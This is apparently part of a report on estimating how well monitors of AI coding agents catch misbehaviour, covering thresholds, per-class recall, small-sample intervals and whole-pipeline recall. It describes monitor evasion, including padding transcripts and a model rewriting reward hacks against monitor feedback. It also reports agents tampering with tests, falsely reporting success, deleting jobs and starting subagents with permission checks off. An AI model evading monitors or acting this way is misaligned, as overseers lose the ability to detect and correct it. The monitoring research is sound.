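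When researchers added a large amount of harmless text to transcripts that contained misbehaviour, the Mythos Preview monitors' recall generally fell, and in one test it fell drastically. Synthetic transcripts are often much shorter than real sessions, so a company could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of source. It can check for this by adding ordinary work from real sessions to its synthetic transcripts until the lengths match.

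Searching for misses has a separate effect on a monitor's score, which Anthropic measured on a third monitor that watches the model during training. That monitor caught about 90% of a set of known reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe problems. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of hacks that the monitor caught reliably to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor would still have rated every hack as severe. When the model then got up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severe level.

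In that experiment, the extra attempts and feedback reduced the share of hacks the monitor caught from 100% to about 60%, even though the type of cheating and the monitor stayed the same. This helps explain why METR's best attack worked almost every time while most attacks by a model failed. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train the model against this monitor.

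Several of the smallest groups may well differ in difficulty, but they have too few examples to prove that or to support any other explanation of their scores. The monitor caught all three organisms, all five red-team transcripts and five of the seven reckless sessions. These results are all compatible with the same true recall of, say, 85%. At that recall, the monitor would catch all three organisms 61% of the time, catch all five red-team transcripts 44% of the time, and miss two or more of the seven reckless sessions about 28% of the time.

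### Which comparisons are fair

When two versions of a monitor score the same examples, the results fairly show which version catches more of them at the thresholds used. The two columns for Mythos Preview use the same examples, so they support the claim that the later version catches more of that model's completed side tasks, though it also flags more ordinary traffic.

Another fair comparison is between an example and an edited copy of it. Anthropic made such comparisons by removing talk of a side goal, adding harmless text or having the model rewrite a reward hack. Only the edited feature changes, so the edit must have caused any consistent difference in score. These tests are the best evidence here about causes, but none compares real failures with invented ones.

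The results of one version of a monitor on different groups of examples, such as auto mode's 17% and 5.7%, show where that monitor is weak, so a company can use them to decide which examples to collect next. They don't show whether real failures are harder to catch than synthetic ones, because none of the comparisons between sources uses the same class of failure for both. Comparisons between different companies' monitors are even weaker evidence, since the threshold, the labels and the unit usually differ too.

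A company could run the missing experiment itself. It would take each real failure in one class and make a synthetic example of the same failure, in a different session of similar length. It would then run one version of the monitor on both, at one threshold. Suppose it has 52 real overeager actions, as Anthropic did, and gets these invented results:

| | Monitor flags the synthetic example | Monitor misses the synthetic example |
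|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the real failure | 40 | 1 |
| Monitor misses the real failure | 8 | 3 |

Recall is 79% (41 of 52) on the real failures and 92% (48 of 52) on the synthetic ones. Only the nine pairs with different results show which kind is easier to catch, and in eight of them the monitor caught the synthetic example. If the source made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The company would have fairly good evidence that its synthetic examples of overeager actions are too easy for this monitor. It would need to repeat the experiment for other failure classes, and for the next model's failures once it had found enough of them.

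## Combining the sources into a recall estimate

By the time a company has searched its logs and run its tests, it may hold a few real failures of the new agent, several dozen from test scenarios and hundreds of synthetic transcripts. It can turn them into an estimate of recall in seven steps:

1. Reset the monitor's threshold using the new agent's ordinary sessions.
2. Sort the positives by failure class and by source.
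3. Hold back a test part that nobody uses to improve the monitor.
4. Calculate recall for each class on the test part.
5. Weight each class by its estimated share of the new agent's real failures.
6. Work out how far off the result could be.
7. Report the range, the class figures, the threshold and the assumptions.

### Resetting the threshold

A threshold that suited the old agent may flag too much or too little of the new one's work. Suppose the company used a threshold of 70, which flagged 1% of the old agent's sessions. The new agent works for longer and runs more commands that look risky, so the same threshold flags 2.5% of its sessions. If reviewers can handle only 1%, the company has to raise the threshold, perhaps to 82. The monitor might catch 94 of 110 test positives at 70 but only 86 at 82, so recall measured at the old threshold would be too high. If the new agent's sessions instead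 score lower, the company can lower the threshold and gain recall without more reviewing.

To find the new threshold, the company scores a random sample of the new agent's sessions and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, about 100 score above the threshold, and the true share of sessions above it is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. The sample has to come from the traffic the monitor will read, with the same users and session lengths.

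This method treats the share of sessions flagged as the false positive rate, which is reasonable when one session in 10,000 contains a failure but not when misbehaviour is common. At the 1.9% rate that Transluce found for severe monitor evasion, every session above the threshold could be a real case. Someone should therefore read a sample of the flagged sessions before the company raises the threshold to exclude them.

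### Sorting the positives and holding some back

Each positive needs labels for its failure class and its source. Attacks that testers kept because the monitor missed them belong in a separate worst-case figure, not in the average. Failures that only the monitor found can't count towards its recall at all.

Some classes may need splitting by session length. When Anthropic placed 200,000 tokens of harmless work before each MonitorBench Hard example, the recall of its later prompt+completion monitor over Mythos Preview fell from 87% to 63%. With another 200,000 tokens after each example, recall was 32%, though Anthropic considers this test less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times within one transcript. The same monitor still flagged 87% of Anthropic's own examples with 400,000 tokens before each one. A company whose agent works for hours should check whether its own monitor's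 recall falls in long sessions.

The company then splits the positives into one set for improving the monitor and another for testing it, before anybody sees which ones the monitor misses. All versions of one incident or template go into the same set. If real failures are scarce, it makes sense to save them for the test and improve the monitor with synthetic ones.

Tuning the monitor on the test part would inflate the recall estimate. A developer who reads the 24 missed positives and adds a line to the monitor's instructions for each might raise the score from 86 to 105 out of 110, but the monitor may be no better at catching new failures. Choosing the version that scores best on the test part also inflates the estimate, though less. If 15 prompts all have a true recall of 0.75 and the company tries each on 40 positives, the best score would average about 0.87 if their results varied independently.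 The real inflation would be smaller because the prompts would tend to miss the same hard examples.

Anthropic uses a similar division when it corrects faults in its models. It treats its monitors and audits as a "test set" and doesn't train against them. When one of them reveals a fault, researchers build a small separate evaluation that recreates the fault and try corrections on it, using training data from a third source. A team improving a monitor can do the same by writing new examples of a failure the monitor missed and leaving the original in the test part.

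### A worked example

Suppose the test part holds 110 positives in three classes, and the company has estimated how common each class is among the new agent's real failures. The intervals in the table are 95% intervals.

| Failure class | Share of real failures | Caught | Recall | Interval | Share × recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | 0.5 | 54 of 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.45 |
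| Deleting data | 0.3 | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.21 |
| False reports of success | 0.2 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.08 |
| **Overall** | **1.0** | | **0.74** | **0.66 to 0.82** | |

Pooling the examples would give a recall of 86 out of 110, or 0.78. That is too high because false reports make up 9% of the test part but 20% of real failures, and the monitor is worst at catching them.

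The overall interval comes from the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between samples:

standard error = √(*w*₁²*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/*n*ₖ),

where *w* is a class's share, *r* its recall and *n* its number of test positives. Here the standard error is about 0.043, and 1.96 times that on either side of 0.74 gives 0.66 to 0.82. The formula is rough for a class with only ten examples, and it breaks down when the monitor catches every example in a class, because it then treats that recall as certain. A simulation avoids this. The company draws a plausible recall for each class many times over, from a distribution that reflects its counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted totals.

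More than half of the uncertainty comes from the ten false reports. If the monitor had the same recall on thirty more of them, the interval would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.80, whereas thirty more cases of tampering would hardly change it.

The table assumes that recall within each class is similar across sources, and the company has to check this. For example, the 54 of 60 tampering examples that the monitor caught could be 6 of 10 real failures and 48 of 50 synthetic ones. With the real failures alone, recall on tampering would be 0.60 and total recall 0.59. But ten real failures are too few to justify ignoring the fifty synthetic examples. As a compromise, the company can count each synthetic example as a fraction of a real one, which statisticians call a power prior. If that fraction is one-fifth, recall on tampering would be 0.78 and total recall 0.68. No experiment has established the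 right fraction, so the company should show the result for several.

### Why the class shares are the weakest input

The company can improve its recall estimate for a class by making more examples of it, but those examples don't show how common the class is. To estimate that, it has to rely on failures that happened unprompted, and it will have few of those. If random reading turned up 30 failures and 6 were false reports, the true share of false reports among failures could be from about 10% to 37%.

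Test scenarios are a poor substitute. Anthropic notes that failure rates in its built scenarios may differ between models partly because its researchers didn't find the setup most likely to make a particular model fail. A failure's importance for deployment also depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise there.

The monitor's own catches also give a biased estimate of each failure class's share. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of internal use had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and very rarely starting subagents with those checks switched off. All this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The list is useful for naming failure classes, but a class that the monitor rarely catches would be under-represented or absent.

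If a company knows the monitor's recall on each class, it can correct for this by dividing the number of failures caught in each class by that recall. In the worked example, 100 real failures would consist of 50 cases of tampering, 30 deletions and 20 false reports, of which the monitor would catch 45, 21 and 8. Without the correction, false reports would seem to make up 11% of failures instead of 20%. But the true recall on false reports could be 0.17 or 0.69 rather than 0.40. Dividing the 8 caught reports by those values gives a total of 47 or 12 false reports, and overall recall would be 0.58 or 0.81. This method can't estimate the number of failures in a class that the monitor never catches.

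Because the shares are so uncertain, the company should try more than one set. With shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which assume twice as many false reports, the same class recalls give a total recall of 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.79). The company should also allow for failures that nobody has collected. If an unseen class makes up 10% of real failures and the first set of shares describes the rest, total recall ranges from 0.67, if the monitor misses all of the unseen class, to 0.77, if it catches all of it.

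Under the least and most favourable of these assumptions, and allowing for sampling error, recall ranges from roughly 0.48 to 0.84. This isn't a 95% interval, because nobody has put probabilities on the assumptions. It is still more useful than "0.74", because somebody deciding whether the agent can work unattended can see that the monitor may miss half of the agent's failures. The calculation also shows that more examples of false reports, and a better estimate of how common they are, would narrow the range most.

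### What small and repetitive sets can show

Some of the published results in the previous section are based on very few examples. The table shows two standard 95% intervals for several of them, along with the result of a test described below. The exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be, while the Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average.

| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
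|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 model organisms flagged | 29% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 inserted transcripts surfaced | 28% to 99% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 7 reckless sessions flagged | 29% to 96% | 36% to 92% |
| 9 of 52 overeager actions missed | 8% to 30% | 9% to 30% |

A monitor with a true recall of 29% would catch three organisms out of three about one time in forty. Catching all three is a reason to keep using the monitor, but three organisms are too few to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one. The 52 overeager actions are enough to rule out miss rates of 5% and 50%.

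These intervals also assume that each example is independent of the others, and in a generated set that is rarely true. Suppose a company has 1,000 synthetic transcripts made from 25 templates, 40 from each. If the monitor catches one version of a template, it will probably catch most of the others. Statisticians measure this with the within-template correlation, which is 0 if versions of a template are no more alike than any two examples, and 1 if the monitor always treats them the same. The set is then worth as many independent examples as

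effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*),

where *N* is the number of examples, *m* the number per template and *c* the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 transcripts are worth 1,000 / 20.5, or about 49. If the monitor catches 900 of them, the interval for its recall is about 78% to 96%, not the 88% to 92% that a simple calculation would give.

Generating another 1,000 transcripts from the same templates would raise the effective sample size from 48.8 to 49.4, but spreading the original 1,000 over 250 templates would raise it to 400. So the effort should go into new situations and new ways of failing.

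The company can estimate the correlation from its own results or avoid the formula by resampling. To resample, it draws 25 templates at random, with repeats allowed, includes every transcript made from each, and calculates recall. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that look for errors in models' reasoning, warns that resampling related traces separately would make the intervals too narrow. With only a few templates, even resampling whole templates tends to understate the uncertainty.

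Real failures can also come in clusters. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, the model had been told it had no internet access when it did. The four may therefore count as little more than one example when estimating recall on other kinds of overreach. Repeated runs have the same problem. Anthropic's three runs on each MonitorBench Hard example give 60 verdicts on only 20 situations.

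### Recall of the whole pipeline

A flag prevents nothing if a later filter discards it or a reviewer dismisses it. For a monitor that reviews finished work, the figure that matters is the share of real failures that somebody recognises and acts on. For each failure class,

pipeline recall = coverage × first-flag recall × share that passes the filter × share that reviewers escalate.

Coverage is the share of failures that occur in sessions the monitor reads. Each later term counts only the failures that got through the stage before it.

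Coverage can be low even at a company with an elaborate monitoring system. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's prompt+completion monitor in August 2026 read 25% of consequential tool calls from its most common coding-agent setups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. A 25% sample covers more than 25% of the calls, because the monitor also reads what came before each sampled call. If nine more calls follow a harmful one, the monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of the ten, and so reading the harmful one. If the harmful call is the last in its session, the chance is 25%.

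A monitor may read a different share of failures than of traffic. Anthropic argued in April that the gaps in its monitoring probably act like a fixed reduction in recall, because Mythos Preview was unlikely to find and exploit them, but failures can concentrate in the gaps without the model intending it. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, an employee's unlogged agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs and has no monitoring record to confirm that it was a mistake. Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

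The volume of flags makes later filters necessary. In April, the second stage of Anthropic's prompt+completion pipeline removed 95% of the first-stage flags, then condensed the rest so that a researcher saw about 30 transcript summaries a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and the stage surfaced four. Anthropic did not run this test on the completion-only monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without checking the effect on recall.

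Two real incidents suggest that the second-stage filter's recall depends heavily on the failure class. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted cluster jobs in bulk. The monitor flagged both incidents, so a test of the monitor alone would have counted them as successes. But the filter surfaced neither, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see both incidents.

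The next table extends the worked example to a whole pipeline. All its figures are invented except the shares and first-flag recalls already given. In the example, the filter often fails to pass on deletions, and reviewers often accept false reports as true.

| | Tampering with tests | Deleting data | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real failures | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
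| First-flag recall | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Passes the filter | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reviewers escalate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Pipeline recall** | **0.62** | **0.16** | **0.18** |

Weighting by the shares gives a pipeline recall of 0.39, about half of the 0.74 for the first flag. Pipeline recall would rise to only 0.41 if the monitor flagged 90% of deletions, but to 0.49 if the filter let through 90% of flagged deletions.

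Testing the pipeline end to end is better than multiplying separate estimates for each stage. The company inserts labelled positives into ordinary traffic, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counts how many the reviewers escalate. Someone has to be ready to call off the response whenever an inserted positive is escalated. The positives can come from the test part, as long as nobody tunes the filter on it.

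Low pipeline recall may be enough to discover that an agent has a fault, since one catch can start an investigation. If recall is 0.16 and misses are independent, the company would catch at least one of five deletions 58% of the time. But if the filter discards every accidental deletion, the company will catch none of them, however many occur.

Anthropic relies partly on repeated attempts in its own assessment. It argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once. It reasons that even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, a model would usually attack either never or at least twice. With many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack at that rate is about 37%. But the remaining 63% includes the cases with no attack, and among models that attack at all at this rate, about 58% would attack only once. The argument is stronger for models that attack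 more often, which are also easier to catch before release.

### What to report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of the monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI knew to have published anything about monitoring their own agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard what they flag. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only obvious cases.

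GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a real misaligned model might carry out.

The first three recommendations correspond to the terms of the pipeline formula, with the monitor and filter combined. Anthropic's four-out-of-five result is a small example of the test the second one calls for. Detection time matters because a pipeline that eventually catches 60% of deletions may catch only 20% before the backups expire. A company could therefore report recall within a day as well as total recall. The fifth recommendation is the hardest for outsiders to check, since a company would have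 to publish some of its synthetic transcripts or show them to a reviewer.

Outside reviewers have had limited access so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report using only its internal text. They expect broader access under later agreements. A reviewer with only the text can check the reasoning but can't relabel a positive or rerun a monitor.

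Readers could miss a change in the mix of failures if a company reports only the four figures that GovAI asks for, so the company should add recall by class and source, the threshold and the labelling rule. For the worked example, the report might read: "At a threshold that flags 1% of the new agent's sessions, the monitor caught 54 of 60 cases of test tampering, 28 of 40 deletions and 4 of 10 false reports. We estimate overall recall at 0.74, with a range of 0.48 to 0.84 under other plausible assumptions. An estimated 39% of failures reach someone who acts on them." The report should also give the date and the versions of the agent and monitor, so that nobody applies the figures to a later version.

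### When to measure again

The best available source of positives changes as people use the new agent, so the company should plan for three measurements.

| Stage | Leading source | What the company can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Test scenarios run on the new model, with model organisms and synthetic transcripts for classes that the scenarios don't produce | Recall by class, with a provisional threshold from harmless test runs |
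| At launch | Failures from staff use, and synthetic transcripts based on them | A first weighted total with a wide range, and a threshold from staff sessions |
| After the first months | Real failures found without the monitor's help, and random reading | Better class shares, recall on real failures, and pipeline recall |

Before internal use, an overall recall figure would depend on guesses about each class's share of misbehaviour, so the recall figures for each class are more informative. If the monitor has changed, the company can also rerun the old positives as a regression test. Little of this will reveal unexpected failures. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* emphasises that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards,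 and argues that control should therefore depend more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before release.

At launch, the company should reset the threshold again within days, because customers may give the agent different work than staff do. After the first months, it can replace synthetic positives with real ones class by class and see how far off its early estimate was. If recall is 0.50 on real deletions but was 0.70 on synthetic ones, the company has a rough idea of how much to discount recall measured on synthetic deletions for the next model. Capture-recapture can help estimate how many failures remain unfound, subject to the bias described earlier.

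Some events call for a new measurement without waiting for the next stage, though few of them require the whole procedure:

| What has changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The developer has retrained the agent | The threshold, new positives and class shares |
| The monitor's instructions or underlying model | The regression test, the threshold and recall by class |
| A later filter | The end-to-end test |
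| The sessions that the monitor reads | Coverage, the threshold and class shares |
| The share of ordinary sessions flagged, by more than chance explains | The threshold, after someone reads a sample of the flagged sessions |
| A failure of a kind missing from the labelled set | New positives of that class, and the weighted total |

A model can be retrained without its name changing. During the pilot use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training to discourage the model from escalating its privileges, deleting things destructively and exceeding its task. Monitoring coverage can also change quickly. Anthropic extended its monitoring in August, so any earlier coverage figure would be too low.

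Each round of measurement also uses up test examples. Once developers have read the monitor's misses and changed its instructions in response, those examples can join the regression test, but the next recall estimate needs positives the developers haven't seen. A company that finds 20 new real failures in a quarter could have a labeller who doesn't work on the monitor confirm 10 of them, then set those 10 aside, unread by the developers, for the next estimate.
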